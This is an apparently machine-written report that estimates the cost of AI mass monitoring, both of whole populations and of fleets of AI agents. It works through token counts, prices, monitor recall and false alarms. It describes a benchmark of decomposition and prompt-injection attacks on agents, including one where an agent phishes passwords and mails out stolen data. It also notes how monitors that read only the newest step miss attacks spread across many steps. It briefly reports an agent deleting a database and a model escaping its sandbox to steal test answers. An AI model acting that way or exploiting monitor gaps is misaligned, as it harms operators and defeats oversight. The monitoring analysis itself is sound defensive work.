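# When does AI monitoring of everyone, or of every AI agent, become affordable? Inference costs and the limits of mass monitoring

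## The question and the terms needed to answer it

Mass monitoring means examining everything that a large group says or does, instead of examining only suspects chosen in advance. The group can be the people of a country, whose calls and messages interest a government. It can also be a company's AI agents, which are programs built on language models that carry out tasks such as writing software with little supervision. Both kinds of monitoring require reading and interpreting the record, which for most of history meant paying people to do it. Large language models can now do much of the reading. Their suppliers charge by the amount of text, and the price of a fixed level of ability falls several-fold a year.

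Many writers conclude that governments and companies already hold more data than their staff can read, that AI removes this limit for a price, and that little else prevents mass surveillance once the price fits the budget. The journalist James Ball (2026), in *We’re sleepwalking into an AI surveillance dystopia*, calls all-pervasive surveillance "a matter of policy and budget priorities alone". The part of this claim about money can be checked with arithmetic. But the claim also depends on the assumption that reading capacity is what is scarce, which price calculations alone cannot settle.

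### More data than anyone could read

There is good evidence that agencies collected more communications than people read, though much of it concerns one agency, the US National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications. *Unopposed Motion of the American Civil Liberties Union* (2026), a court filing by that group and the Center for Democracy and Technology, both civil liberties groups, cites press reports, some from as far back as 2013, that the NSA collected nearly 200 million text messages and nearly 5 billion mobile phone location records a day. If a person needed five seconds to read each text message, one day's messages would take about 280,000 hours, so about 35,000 people would have to work a full shift every day to keep up.

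Ball, who reported on the NSA documents that Edward Snowden leaked in 2013, recalls that when Congress asked what this had achieved, the agency could cite only one donation of $8,500 to the Somali group al-Shabab. That could be because the agency had too few readers or because there was little to find, so it's weaker evidence of a shortage of readers than it looks.

The US Treasury's Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN) receives roughly 4 million reports of suspicious transactions a year and reads almost none of them, according to the Complex Systems podcast episode *Cheap cognition and the end of practical obscurity, with Garrison Lovely*. The reports go unread even though somebody has already judged the activity they describe to be suspicious.

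The agencies say much the same. Defense One's *NSA wants AI to help analysts sift vast data troves* (2026) quotes David Imbordino, head of the NSA's cybersecurity directorate, telling a conference in September 2026 that "Volume has always been a problem." The complaint predates language models. The South China Morning Post once carried a news agency story about US spy agencies swamped by raw data, at a time when the CIA counted 137 AI projects. The agencies never relied on human readers alone. The Cipher Brief, a national security publication, describes an NSA program that identifies speakers and translates more than 90 languages, so that analysts see only the relevant fraction of millions of intercepts. The agencies still ran short of the kind of attention that those filters couldn't replace.

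Some legal rules depended on the shortage of human analysts. James Clapper, then director of national intelligence, told a Senate hearing in 2013 that the NSA did not collect data on millions of Americans. He later defended the answer by citing a 1982 Defense Department manual under which, according to the blog emptysqua.re, data counts as "collected" only once a human analyst reads it. Other rules require agencies to delete most unreviewed information about Americans after five years, unless a senior official states in writing an intelligence reason to keep it. Just Security's *AI and Warrantless Foreign Intelligence Surveillance* points out that a model could draft more of these reasons than any workforce could. Agencies would then delete far less data, even though the rule had not changed.

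It is hard to know how far agencies have gone in using AI for monitoring. Privacy International's *Artificial Intelligence Agencies* (November 2026) had to rely on leaked documents, procurement requests and cryptic public statements. At least some states have started, since Sabin (2026) reported in *Governments are turning to Claude to automate spying* that surveillance operations already use Anthropic's model Claude.

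### Surveillance and spying

In *The Internet Enabled Mass Surveillance. AI Will Enable Mass Spying* (2023), an essay on his blog, the security technologist Bruce Schneier distinguishes surveillance, which collects data about people, from spying, which requires understanding what they say. In his example, a private detective asked to put a man under surveillance reports where he went, whom he talked to and what he bought, while a detective asked to spy on him plants a bug and reports what he said. Phones, payment cards and web tracking automated surveillance, so companies and governments could do it to everyone. Spying stayed rare because someone still had to listen to the recordings. Schneier expected AI to remove that limit, since a model can summarise an hour's meeting or sort millions of conversations by topic.

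The essay also stresses that stored data lets people investigate the past. They can use surveillance data to find out where a person was last year, and stored conversations to find out whether anyone told that person to do what they did. An agency that can't afford to read this year's messages can therefore keep them, if storage is cheap and the law allows it, and read them when doing so costs less.

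Schneier returned to the distinction several times in 2026. *AI and Spying* (Schneier, 2026), a law journal piece, still places the era of mass spying just ahead. *AI Surveillance Is Being Supercharged*, written with Jon Penney and published in July, places it in the present. Schneier and Penney say that work on the contents of communications that used to need human analysts "is now automated" in substance. *The Realities of AI Video Surveillance* (2026), a blog post from June, relays a Financial Times report that newer video tools accept searches in ordinary language, such as for two men handing a bag to each other, while older tools offered a few dozen preset searches. Neither the 2023 essay nor the one with Penney puts a price on any of this.

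The video case strains the original wording, because a camera records what people do and a model now interprets it. *The age of spying* (Yank-Jacobs, 2026) quotes Zoe Hitzig, a former OpenAI researcher, who makes a different distinction, that surveillance tracks actions and spying works out intent. Some monitoring also looks like spying but isn't yet. Just Security notes that the NSA recorded virtually every mobile call made in the Bahamas and kept each for 30 days, but nobody learns what was said in a stored call until a person or a machine listens to it. For estimating costs, the useful distinction is between collecting records, which requires taps, sensors and storage, and understanding them. Language models mainly change the cost of understanding.

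### Tokens, monitors and errors

Suppliers of language models charge by the token for what a model reads. A token is the unit a model processes, usually a short common word or a piece of a longer one. A thousand words of English come to roughly 1,300 tokens on average. Models that accept sound or images turn those into tokens too.

Inference means running a trained model on new input. Training, the process that produces the model, is a separate and largely one-off expense, which an operator who rents or downloads a model mostly avoids. Suppliers charge more for the tokens a model writes (output) than for the tokens it reads (input). This favours monitoring, because a monitor may read ten thousand tokens and write a one-word verdict, although one that reasons at length before answering loses some of the advantage.

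In this report, a monitor is any model or program, including a keyword filter, that reads communications or agents' actions and flags some of them. Its coverage is the share of the whole that it reads. A monitor can miss real targets or flag harmless messages and actions. If it reads a million messages, 100 of them from people plotting a crime, and flags 80 of those 100, its recall is 80%. If it also flags 1% of the harmless messages, its false alarm rate is 1%. Even that low rate produces almost 10,000 false alarms, so fewer than one flag in a hundred is correct. This happens because the base rate, the share of all messages that are real targets, is low.

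Most monitors give each item a score and flag whatever scores above a threshold. Raising the threshold produces fewer false alarms but misses more targets. *The Limits of Authoritarian AI*, an April 2026 article in the Journal of Democracy, calls this "the autocrat's calibration dilemma" and argues that more data or better engineering won't remove it. The article is right that operators of any imperfect monitor still face this tradeoff, but better engineering can make it less severe by catching more targets with fewer false alarms.

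### The cost formula

With these terms the cost of monitoring for a year comes to:

> Yearly cost = tokens produced × coverage × number of readers × price per token + cost of following up alarms + fixed costs

The number of readers is how many times monitors read the same token, so it is two if two models each check everything. The price per token should include the cost of the monitor's own short output. Fixed costs are what the operator pays regardless of volume, such as the cost of engineers and secure computers.

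FinCEN's 4 million unread reports illustrate how the parts of the cost compare. The number of reports is the podcast's figure, and the other inputs are round assumptions. Suppose a report averages 1,000 tokens and a model costs $1 per million tokens. Reading every report once then takes 4 billion tokens and costs $4,000. If the monitor flags 1% of the reports and an investigator at $60 an hour spends an hour on each, the investigations take 40,000 hours and cost $2.4 million, six hundred times as much as the reading. Fixed costs of $1 million bring the total to about $3.4 million, and halving the token price would save $2,000 of that. The proportions can be very different when there is more material and fewer flags. Public estimates often include only the cost of running the model, as in the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel's figure for having a model watch every security camera in America.

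Whether a given total is affordable depends on who pays. According to emptysqua.re, advertising networks probably won't use language models on people's data any time soon, because a reading costs far more than the fractions of a cent at stake in an ad auction. A government could readily pay the same price. Each operator therefore has its own affordability threshold, the most it could pay per year for a given coverage.

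### When a limit binds

An operator that could afford to monitor more may still not do it. Economists would call a limit on monitoring, even an expensive one, a binding constraint only if loosening it, with everything else held the same, would change how much monitoring is done.

Suppose an agency has $10 million a year to spend on reading messages. People in its country write a trillion tokens of messages a year, and encryption keeps 80% of them out of the agency's reach. At $10 per million tokens, the agency can read the other 200 billion for $2 million. Access to the data is therefore the binding constraint on coverage. Halving the price would cut the bill to $1 million but leave coverage at 20%. If the agency obtained the encrypted messages instead, it could read the full trillion tokens at the original price without exceeding its budget.

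The same agency would have faced a different limit when reading cost $100 per million tokens. Its $10 million would have bought 100 billion tokens, or 10% coverage, leaving another 100 billion that it had access to but couldn't afford to read. Halving the price to $50 would have doubled coverage. Any further cut would only save money, because the agency could already read everything it had access to. At exactly $50, neither a lower price nor better access would raise coverage on its own. A long run of falling prices therefore doesn't prove that monitoring will keep growing.

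Factors other than price and access can also limit monitoring. emptysqua.re predicts that the shortage of AI chips will delay mass surveillance only briefly, and expresses no confidence that the law will do better. There may also be too few staff to act on alarms. Ball's phrase about policy and budget names two possible limits, and a cheaper model makes a budget go further but doesn't remove a legal ban.

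### Fixed and growing volume

The formula applies to a population and to an AI fleet, which is all the running copies of AI models that one developer or operator is responsible for. There are practical reasons to monitor a fleet. Barath Raghavan and Schneier, in a September 2026 piece excerpted in Schneier on Security's *Essays* (2026), describe an agent that deleted a company's database and its backups during a routine task, and an unreleased OpenAI model that left its isolated test environment and broke into another company to steal the test answers. An operator that read every action as it happened might have stopped either incident. It could also get the data easily, because the agents run on systems it controls or rents.

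The larger difference is in the first term of the formula. People talk and type for a limited number of hours a day, and populations change slowly, so the number of words a country produces in a year is roughly fixed. If the price of reading those words falls fivefold, so does the total bill. If the price keeps falling, the bill eventually drops below any fixed budget.

The share of those words that somebody records can grow. Schneier on Security observed in 2023 that voice assistants were already listening everywhere but that nobody was yet saving the conversations. In an essay that Yank-Jacobs quotes, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argues that AI makes broader collection more attractive because a model could transcribe and interpret material that nobody could have sorted through before. Collection of speech and writing can grow only until it covers everything people say. Video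 has a much higher ceiling, since an operator can always put up more cameras.

A fleet's output has no natural ceiling of this kind. The fall in price that makes the monitor cheaper also makes the agents cheaper, and operators tend to respond by running more of them. Say the price of all inference halves and the operator triples the fleet's output. The monitoring bill goes up by half. But so does the cost of running the fleet, which makes a budget in dollars the wrong yardstick. The better one is monitoring overhead, the cost of monitoring as a share of the cost of running the fleet. If every token an agent handles costs the operator one blended price, the reading part of the overhead is

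> coverage × number of readers × monitor's price per token ÷ agent's price per token

and the number of tokens cancels out. A single monitor that reads everything at a tenth of the agent's price adds 10%, whether the fleet produces a billion tokens or a quadrillion.

The cost of following up alarms doesn't cancel out. If the flag rate stays the same, three times the output produces three times as many alarms, and if people check them, their wages don't halve when the price of inference does. In the example, the cost of follow-up triples while the running cost rises by half, so the cost of follow-up doubles relative to the running cost.

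## Counting the tokens to be read

The cost formula starts with the number of tokens a group produces. People produce most of theirs by talking, and psychologists have a fairly good idea of how much people talk because they have had volunteers wear recorders as they went about their day.

### Speech and writing

The usual estimate of how much a person speaks, 16,000 words a day, comes from a 2007 study of university students by the psychologist Matthias Mehl and colleagues. Participants wore devices that recorded short clips of sound through the day, and the researchers counted the words in the clips and scaled up to a full day. *Do women talk more than men?* (Blue, 2025) describes a larger follow-up that pooled 22 samples, with 2,197 participants and about 630,000 clips. On average the men spoke 11,950 words a day and the women 13,349, so a population with equal numbers of each would average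 about 12,650.

The lower figure is the better one to use, since the follow-up had more than five times as many participants and went beyond students. It's still a weak basis for a world total because the participants came from only four countries, as The Psychologist, a British magazine, points out. Some people talk far more than others, which averages out over millions of people, but a difference between countries would not. The totals below are also slightly too high because they treat small children as average talkers.

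*Photons = Tokens* (Litowitz, Polson and Sokolov, 2026), an attempt at a balance sheet of the world's AI use, converts at 0.75 words per token. At that rate, the 12,650 words a person says in a day come to about 17,000 tokens, and 8 billion people say about 100 trillion words, or 136 trillion tokens, a day. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, also used the figure of 100 trillion words in a February 2024 post, covered in The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Generating About 100 Billion Words Per Day*. *Output per frontier AI model* (Thompson, 2026) assumes 20,000 words per person and gets 213 trillion tokens. The recordings show fewer words than that, and each person would have to write more than 7,000 words a day to make up the difference.

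Good evidence is scarcer for writing than for speech. WhatsApp users sent about 100 billion messages a day in 2020, or around 12 for every person alive, and WhatsApp is only one of several messaging services. Suppose a person sends 30 ten-word messages a day, writes three 100-word emails, and adds 150 words of posts and comments. That makes 750 words, or 1,000 tokens. These figures are guesses, and office workers in rich countries surely write more. But even if the true total is three times as high, people write less than a fifth as much as they say.

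### Sound and pictures

An operator can transcribe a call and have a model read the transcript, or give the audio directly to a model that accepts it. Audio takes many more tokens. Audio models typically turn each second of sound into a fixed number of tokens, regardless of what is said. Google's documentation for its Gemini models has listed the rate as 32 tokens per second. People speak roughly 150 words a minute, so a minute of speech takes about 200 tokens as a transcript and 1,920 as audio.

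On these figures a person talks for about 84 minutes a day, which makes 160,000 tokens of audio. A microphone that stays on for all 16 waking hours produces 1.8 million, because silence takes as many tokens as speech. OpenAI's speech models have used only ten tokens for each second of a user's voice. At that rate, raw audio takes three times as many tokens as a transcript, instead of nearly ten times as many. The extra tokens give the operator tone of voice, hesitation and background noise, but for many purposes a transcript would be enough.

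With video, software usually picks out still frames at a set interval and the model converts each one into tokens. For one camera running all day:

> Tokens per day = (86,400 ÷ seconds between frames) × tokens per frame

In *The most important question nobody's asking about AI*, Dwarkesh Patel's estimate for America's security cameras assumes one frame every ten seconds and 1,000 tokens a frame. Each camera then produces 8,640 frames and 8.64 million tokens a day, about as many tokens as 500 people speak in a day. The daily total would rise to 86 million tokens at one frame a second and fall to 1.4 million at one frame a minute.

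The sampling interval also determines which events are captured. If one man takes three seconds to hand another a bag, a camera sampled every ten seconds has a 30% chance of catching any of it. To be sure of one frame, the operator has to sample every three seconds, which more than triples the tokens, and one frame may not be enough to tell who gave the bag to whom. Tokens per frame also vary, from under a hundred for a small, coarse frame to more than a thousand for a detailed one. Sampling a camera every second at 1,000 tokens per frame produces 600 times as many tokens as sampling it every minute at 100 tokens per frame.

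### Three populations

The table applies these rates to a country of 25 million people (slightly fewer than Australia has), a country of 340 million (about as many as the United States has), and the whole world. The last three columns are in trillions of tokens a year.

| | Tokens per person per day | 25 million people | 340 million people | 8 billion people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text that people write | 1,000 | 9 | 120 | 2,900 |
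| Speech, transcribed | 17,000 | 160 | 2,100 | 50,000 |
| The same speech as raw audio | 160,000 | 1,500 | 20,000 | 470,000 |
| Camera footage | 2,540,000 | 23,000 | 320,000 | 7,400,000 |

Footage comes to about 2,500 times as many tokens as text and 150 times as many as transcribed speech. Using coarse frames of 100 tokens each would cut the footage total tenfold, but it would still be 250 times the text total. The amount of reading involved in "monitoring everyone" therefore depends heavily on which of these is monitored, and an estimate for one is little use for the others.

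The footage row is the least certain. It uses Patel's unsourced figure of 100 million cameras in the United States and assumes that other populations have as many cameras per head, which is probably too many for the world as a whole.

The speech rows have a different problem because they cover everything people say, including at the kitchen table, where there is often no microphone. An agency that could tap every phone call but nothing else would capture only part of that speech. The two speech rows are also alternatives, so they should not be added together.

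### Copies, spam and languages other than English

The table counts each word once, for the person who wrote or said it. Estimates based on traffic can easily count it more than once. If an agency copies the contents of every phone, it gets a message between two people twice and a message in a group of 50 people 50 times. If two phones record the same conversation, it gets the speech twice as well. A program can remove exact copies of a text message very cheaply before any model reads them, so for text, repeated counting inflates estimates more than actual costs, but matching two recordings of one conversation takes more work.

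Email shows how large the error can get. The market research firm Radicati estimated the world's email at about 360 billion messages a day in 2024, or 45 per person. Nearly half of all email is spam, and much of the rest is newsletters, receipts and notifications that no person typed. If the average message is 300 words, the traffic comes to 18,000 tokens per person per day, which is 18 times the text row and slightly more than everything people say aloud. Most of this material consists of machine-written copies that a monitor needs to read once or not at all, so multiplying email traffic by message length wrongly makes text look like as big a job as speech.

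Including languages other than English, by contrast, raises the token count. The program that splits text into tokens is built from sample text, which usually contains a lot of English. It keeps common English words whole but breaks words from languages that are rarer in the sample into fragments, so with some models a sentence in Burmese or Amharic has taken several times as many tokens as its English translation. Most people don't speak English at home, and if the world's text and speech need 1.5 times as many tokens per word as English on average, the first two entries in the last column rise by half. Word counts also vary by language, since one Turkish word can express what takes four words in English. Language doesn't affect the token counts for raw audio and footage, which depend on seconds and frames.

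None of these corrections closes the gap between text and footage. They matter more for an operator whose budget is within a factor of two or three of the cost.

### What AI companies process

The companies that run AI models count every token and publish some of the totals. Google has published the longest series. According to its *I/O 2026* (2026), a summary of announcements at its developer conference, the company processed 9.7 trillion tokens a month in May 2024, roughly 480 trillion a year later, and more than 3,200 trillion in May 2026. The monthly total grew about fiftyfold in the first year and sevenfold in the second.

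That total covers all of Google's products. Traffic on its APIs, the interfaces through which other companies' software sends work to a model, is a better guide to agents, though a lot of it has nothing to do with them. Rijo (2026), in *Gemini app gains 350m users in a year to pass 1bn*, reports that the APIs handled 7 billion tokens a minute in the third quarter of 2025 and nearly 32 billion in the same quarter of 2026, about four and a half times as many. In May 2026 they handled about 19 billion a minute, roughly a quarter of Google's total.

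OpenAI's disclosures are patchier. At its developer event in October 2025, OpenAI (2025) reported that its API was processing 6 billion tokens a minute, a little below Google's rate at the time. The next table compares the published figures with the 136 trillion tokens that people speak in a day.

| What the figure counts | Date | Trillion tokens a day | Relative to all human speech |
|---|---|---|---|
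| Text written by OpenAI's models (The Free Press Journal) | February 2024 | 0.13 | 0.1% |
| All Google products (Google) | May 2024 | 0.3 | 0.2% |
| All Google products (Google) | May 2025 | 15 | 11% |
| OpenAI's API (OpenAI) | October 2025 | 8.6 | 6% |
| All Google products (Google) | May 2026 | 103 | 76% |
| Google's APIs only (Rijo) | Third quarter of 2026 | 46 | 34% |

If Google's total kept growing sevenfold a year after May, it passed the amount people speak around July 2026. AI as a whole passed it sooner, because services in China were already processing about 140 trillion tokens a day in March 2026, slightly more than everyone on Earth says. Litowitz and colleagues estimated the whole world's AI use in mid-2024 at about a trillion tokens a day, which is 125 per person, or one paragraph. Based on the figures in the first table, Google's systems in May 2026 were handling as many tokens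 in 29 hours as Americans write in a year, but at that rate they would have needed about eight years to process one year of American camera footage.

Google serves millions of customers, though, while a fleet of agents belongs to one operator. More than 375 of Google's cloud customers each processed over a trillion tokens in the year to May 2026, and about 160,000 people speak a trillion tokens in a year. Meta's staff put about 60 trillion tokens through Anthropic's Claude models in 30 days that spring, as many as 118 million people speak in the same time. Axios' *Sam Altman dishes on OpenAI's top token user* (2026) reports that OpenAI's heaviest individual user uses 100 billion tokens a month, as many as nearly 200,000 people speak.

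The American Bazaar quotes Altman as saying at the same event that the average per person worldwide is now about 100,000 tokens a month. For 8 billion people, that makes 800 trillion a month, only a quarter of what Google alone reported for May. Altman may have been counting fewer kinds of use or just giving a round number, but an estimate based on his average would be far too low.

### Tokens processed and tokens written

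Most of the company totals include what models read as well as what they write, while the figure for human speech includes only what people say. A fair comparison would add everything people hear or leave out everything models read. In December 2025, a speaker quoted by Thompson guessed that one AI company might be *generating* roughly 10 trillion tokens a day, about 7% of human speech. The speaker expected models at a single company to eventually write more than all of humanity, and then a hundred times more. At the growth rates in the table, that could happen within a few years, but the totals for processed tokens don't show that it has already happened.

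Token totals also rise when models think for longer, because the intermediate steps a reasoning model writes before it answers count as tokens. The Decoder's *Google processed nearly one quadrillion tokens in June, doubling May's total* cites measurements by the testing firm Artificial Analysis in which Google's Gemini Flash 2.5 used about 17 times as many tokens as its predecessor. The Decoder's *Google boasts 1.3 quadrillion tokens each month* argues that such totals mostly measure computing effort and are a poor measure of how much people use the products. That is a fair criticism of Google's marketing, but it matters less here because whoever monitors an agent may well want to read its reasoning, which would add those tokens to the total to be read.

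Repeated context is different, since it adds to the total without adding anything to read. A language model keeps no memory between calls. When an agent takes a step, its software sends the model the entire record so far, including the instructions, the files it has opened and the results of earlier steps, and the model reads it all again. Suppose each step adds 1,000 tokens to the record. At step 1 the model processes 1,000 tokens, at step 2 it processes 2,000, and at step 100 it processes 100,000. Over the whole task:

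> Tokens processed = 1,000 × (1 + 2 + … + 100) = 5,050,000
>
> Tokens in the finished record = 100 × 1,000 = 100,000

The company's counter shows 5 million tokens for a task whose record is 100,000 tokens long. With *n* equal steps, the ratio of counted tokens to tokens in the record is (*n* + 1) ÷ 2, so the longer agents work without a break, the more the published totals overstate the amount of new material. In practice the ratio is usually lower, because software often trims or summarises old steps. If all of Google's API traffic came from agents like this one, its 46 trillion tokens a day would contain less than a trillion tokens of new material. The real figure lies between those two numbers, but Google doesn't publish the breakdown needed to calculate it.

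The formula for monitoring overhead assumes that the monitor reads every token the agent handles. A monitor that reads the finished record once handles only 2% as many tokens in this example, so even at the agent's price per token it would add about 2% to the running cost, not 100%. The true saving is smaller because suppliers charge less for context that a model has just read. A monitor that has to block harmful actions can't wait for the finished record. If it rereads the full history before every step, it processes as many tokens as the agent does. If it reads only the newest step, it stays cheap but may miss an attack that an agent has spread over twenty steps, each harmless on its own.

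## What it costs to read a token today

OpenAI and Anthropic both charge five times as much for a token their current models write as for one they read. The arithmetic is roughly the same for both, about two operations per parameter (a number set during training), but the price gap comes from how often the chip has to fetch the parameters from memory. When a model reads, the whole text is already there, so the chip can fetch the parameters once and apply them to thousands of tokens in parallel. When it writes, each token depends on the one before, so the chip has to fetch all the parameters again for every token.

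Nvidia's H100, a common AI chip, can do roughly 400 trillion useful operations a second and fetch roughly 3 trillion bytes a second from memory. A model with 8 billion parameters of one byte each needs 16 billion operations per token, so at those rates the chip can read 25,000 tokens a second. When it writes a single answer, it produces only about 375 tokens a second, because it has to fetch all 8 billion bytes for each token, which takes almost three thousandths of a second. Suppliers narrow this gap by writing answers for many customers at once, so that one fetch serves all of them.

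If output tokens cost five times as much as input tokens, reading accounts for 99.5% of the cost of a monitor that reads 10,000 tokens and writes a ten-token verdict. If the monitor also writes 2,000 tokens of reasoning before the verdict, reading accounts for about half.

### Prices in late 2026

OpenAI's best public model, GPT-6.2 Astra, costs $8 per million input tokens and the mid-range GPT-6.2 Sol costs $2, according to *Flagship models*, an OpenAI price page that includes the company's November releases. The small GPT-6 Luna costs $0.10. Anthropic's prices are the same in all three tiers. Its frontier model costs $8, according to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*, while Claude Sonnet 5.5 costs $2 and Claude Haiku 5.5 costs $0.10.

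Small open-weight models can be even cheaper. *Tiered Super-Moore's Law* (Du, 2026) collected the March 2026 prices of 318 models on OpenRouter, a service that resells access to many suppliers' models. The cheapest, from the company Liquid, cost $0.01 per million input tokens.

| Dollars per million tokens | Input | Output | Input, bulk rate | Input, cached |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small open-weight model (Liquid, March 2026) | 0.01 | – | – | – |
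| Small model (GPT-6 Luna) | 0.10 | 0.50 | 0.05 | 0.01 |
| Mid-range model (GPT-6.2 Sol) | 2.00 | 10.00 | 1.00 | 0.10 |
| Frontier model (GPT-6.2 Astra) | 8.00 | 40.00 | 4.00 | 0.40 |

Prices in the first column vary by a factor of 800, while the bulk discount halves the price. An estimate therefore depends far more on the choice of model than on whether the operator gets the discount.

The bulk rate is for work that can wait. OpenAI charges half price for requests sent in a batch, and takes 30% or 40% off for background requests that it may take up to two or eight hours to finish. An agency reading last month's messages can accept these delays, but a company that wants to stop an agent before it deletes a database needs an immediate answer and pays the full rate.

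Cached input is text that the supplier has recently processed and stored for reuse. It costs 5% of the normal input price for Sol and Astra, 10% for Luna and 2.5% for Claude Fable 5.2. The discount applies only when a request begins with exactly the same text as an earlier one.

### List prices and running costs

A supplier's list price can be far from what the model costs to run. In July 2026 OpenAI cut the input price of GPT-5.6 Luna from $1.00 to $0.20, according to *Sol now costs over 20% less*, a post on the company's developer forum. The cost of running the same model can hardly have dropped by four fifths overnight, so at least one of the two prices must have been far from cost. OpenAI's *Pricing* also lists a moderation model, which checks text for harmful content, as free.

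Du finds a similar gap between companies. OpenAI charged $15 per million input tokens for its reasoning model o1 in late 2024, and a few months later the Chinese company DeepSeek released a reasoning model at $0.55. Du argues that the higher price reflected market power, because no firm could have sold reasoning profitably at $0.55 if it were inherently expensive. This overstates the case slightly, since the models differed and DeepSeek may have sold at a loss. But the price gap is still good evidence that o1's buyers were paying for more than chips and electricity.

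An operator that runs an open-weight model on its own chips avoids the supplier's margin. The cost is then:

> Cost per million tokens = cost of the chip per hour ÷ millions of tokens it reads per hour

The chip in the earlier example reads 90 million tokens an hour. If it rents for $2 an hour, a round figure, reading costs about $0.022 per million tokens. That is less than a quarter of Luna's list price and a little under half its bulk rate. With a model of 1 billion parameters, the cost would be about $0.003.

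These figures assume that the chip is always busy. If it is busy only a quarter of the time, the 8-billion-parameter model costs $0.09 per million tokens, which saves the operator little or nothing over Luna's list price. Monitoring can keep a chip busy more easily than chat can, because the operator can process a backlog of stored messages during quiet hours. The figures also leave out the cost of engineers, secure buildings and the tokens the monitor writes. An agency that is not allowed to send its intercepts to an outside company cannot avoid these costs.

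Larger models don't always cost proportionally more to run. Du's example is a DeepSeek design with 671 billion parameters that uses only 37 billion for each token. By the same arithmetic, reading with it would cost about $0.10 per million tokens, although the operator would need several chips to hold the model. An operator that runs the agents' own model can spend much less by using a probe, a tiny classifier applied to the model's internal activations. Guan, Chen and Pan (2026) estimated in *When Do Model Internals Help?* that a text monitor, which needs a separate pass through a model, added about 760,000 times as much computation as a probe.

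Transcribing speech costs more than having a model read the transcript, so an estimate that prices only the tokens leaves out most of the cost. OpenAI's list prices for transcription run from $0.003 to $0.006 a minute, so the 84 minutes that a person talks in a day would cost 25 to 50 cents to transcribe. Luna can read the transcript, about 17,000 tokens, for less than a fifth of a cent. Operators with their own chips would pay much less for transcription, since Whisper, one of the models OpenAI sells at $0.006 a minute, can also be downloaded. If a chip that costs $2 an hour transcribes 200 hours of speech in that hour, a day's talk costs about 1.4 cents to transcribe, which is still eight times the cost of having Luna read it.

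### What the monitor sees and how often it looks

The bill also depends on how many times the monitor reads each token. Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi (2026), in *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark*, give a formula for the cost of monitoring one agent's task. In words, it is:

> Cost per task = input price × tokens read, summed over all calls + output price × samples × tokens written, summed over all calls

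A call is one request to the monitor. The number of tokens read depends on how often the operator calls the monitor and how much text each call includes, which might be only the newest message or the whole history. Pramod and colleagues ran most of their monitors on their own machines and averaged five samples, which are repeated answers to the same prompt, to get a steadier score. Their formula counts the cost of the input once per call, however many answers the monitor writes. An operator whose supplier returns only one answer per request would pay for the input five times to get five samples.

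Their benchmark has about 6,200 transcripts of AI agents, and some of the attacks are hard to detect from any single message. In one 72-message transcript, a user asks an agent to draft an email from a company's IT department, then to send it to staff, then to save the replies. The replies contain passwords, and by the end the agent has logged in and mailed out stolen data. Pramod and colleagues call this a decomposition attack because the user splits a harmful goal into harmless-looking requests. The benchmark also covers prompt injection, where the harmful instruction is in something the agent reads, such as an email.

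Rereading the history helps a monitor catch both decomposition attacks and injections. With false alarms capped at 10% of harmless transcripts, a monitor that read only the agent's current message flagged 78% of decomposition attacks, and one that also reread everything before it flagged 94%. For injections, the figures were 82% and 99.7%. Both monitors used Google's open-weight model Gemma 4, which also wrote the agents' side of the transcripts, so the rates might differ for real agents. But rereading the history also helped catch decomposition attacks when the monitors used other companies' models.

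The extra recall is expensive, because a monitor that rereads the history before every step processes as many tokens as the agent does. If the history is *L* tokens long at the end and the operator calls the monitor every *s* tokens:

> Tokens read ≈ *L*² ÷ 2*s*

The next table shows what this costs with GPT-6.2 Sol for the agent in the earlier example, which adds 1,000 tokens at each step. The costs exclude the monitor's output.

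| Steps | Tokens read when rereading at every step | Cost at list price | Cost with caching | Cost of reading the finished record once |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 1.3 million | $2.55 | $0.25 | $0.10 |
| 100 | 5.1 million | $10.10 | $0.75 | $0.20 |
| 200 | 20.1 million | $40.20 | $2.49 | $0.40 |
| 400 | 80.2 million | $160.40 | $8.98 | $0.80 |

Every time the history doubles, the list-price bill roughly quadruples. Caching cuts the bill by 90% or more, because only the newest step is billed at the full rate (or slightly more, as OpenAI charges $2.50 per million tokens to store new text for 30 minutes). But the cached bill still grows nearly with the square of the history's length, and is 3.6 times as large at 400 steps as at 200. If the agent pauses for longer than the storage lasts, the next call costs the full price again.

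Very long histories can cost more than the formula predicts. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* documentation page lists a doubled input rate for any request with more than 272,000 input tokens, and Anthropic's $0.10 rate for Haiku 5.5 applies only to prompts of up to 100,000 tokens.

Calling the monitor less often also saves money. If it rereads the history at every tenth step, a 100-step task takes 550,000 tokens instead of 5 million. But the monitor may then catch an attack too late. Pramod and colleagues measured the gap between an agent's first harmful commitment and its carrying out the attacker's goal. The median was ten messages for decomposition attacks but only two for injections. A monitor that runs at every tenth message would run within a two-message window about one time in five.

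The last part of the formula is the monitor's output. With one prompt, asking Gemma to reason step by step raised its output from 241 tokens per transcript to 16,727. At Luna's prices, writing that many tokens costs as much as reading nearly 84,000. Pramod and colleagues measured the benefit by AUC, the chance that a monitor scores a random harmful transcript higher than a random harmless one. Across four prompts, reasoning raised Gemma's AUC on decomposition attacks by 0.013 to 0.036. Another model, Qwen3.6, wrote 38 to 113 times as much when asked to reason and did slightly worse with every prompt. Long written reasoning therefore looks like poor value when a monitor only has to flag transcripts, at least with models of this size.

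Whether a cheaper model is good enough may depend on the target. On decomposition attacks, monitors that reread the history kept an AUC of at least 0.90 even with a 2-billion-parameter model. On injections, the best of these monitors fell from 0.98 with a 27-billion-parameter model to 0.81 with the 2-billion-parameter one. An estimate that uses the lowest price in the table is therefore only as reliable as the evidence that such a small model can detect the target.

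### Short messages and long instructions

A monitor also has to read its own instructions, which explain what to look for and how to answer. They add little to the cost of reading a long document, but people mostly send short messages. If a 20-token message goes to the monitor with 300 tokens of instructions, the operator pays for 320 tokens, 16 times the length of the message. At Luna's list price, reading a million such messages costs $32, of which $30 is for the instructions.

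When an operator puts many messages into one request, the monitor reads the instructions once for all of them. With 100 messages per request, it reads 2,300 tokens, or 23 per message, and the cost falls to $2.30 per million messages. The operator can combine this with the separate bulk discount, which lowers the cost to $1.15.

Caching also reduces the cost of repeating the instructions. At Luna's cached rate, 300 tokens of instructions cost as much as 30 ordinary tokens, so each message costs the equivalent of 50 tokens instead of 320. This discount combines with the bulk rate. Luna's cached input drops from $0.01 to $0.005 per million tokens in a batch, and Anthropic's *Claude Model Pricing* shows the same halving for Claude Opus 5. With both discounts, a million messages, each sent in its own request, would cost $2.50. However, suppliers have often cached only prompts of at least about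 1,000 tokens, so these instructions might be too short to qualify.

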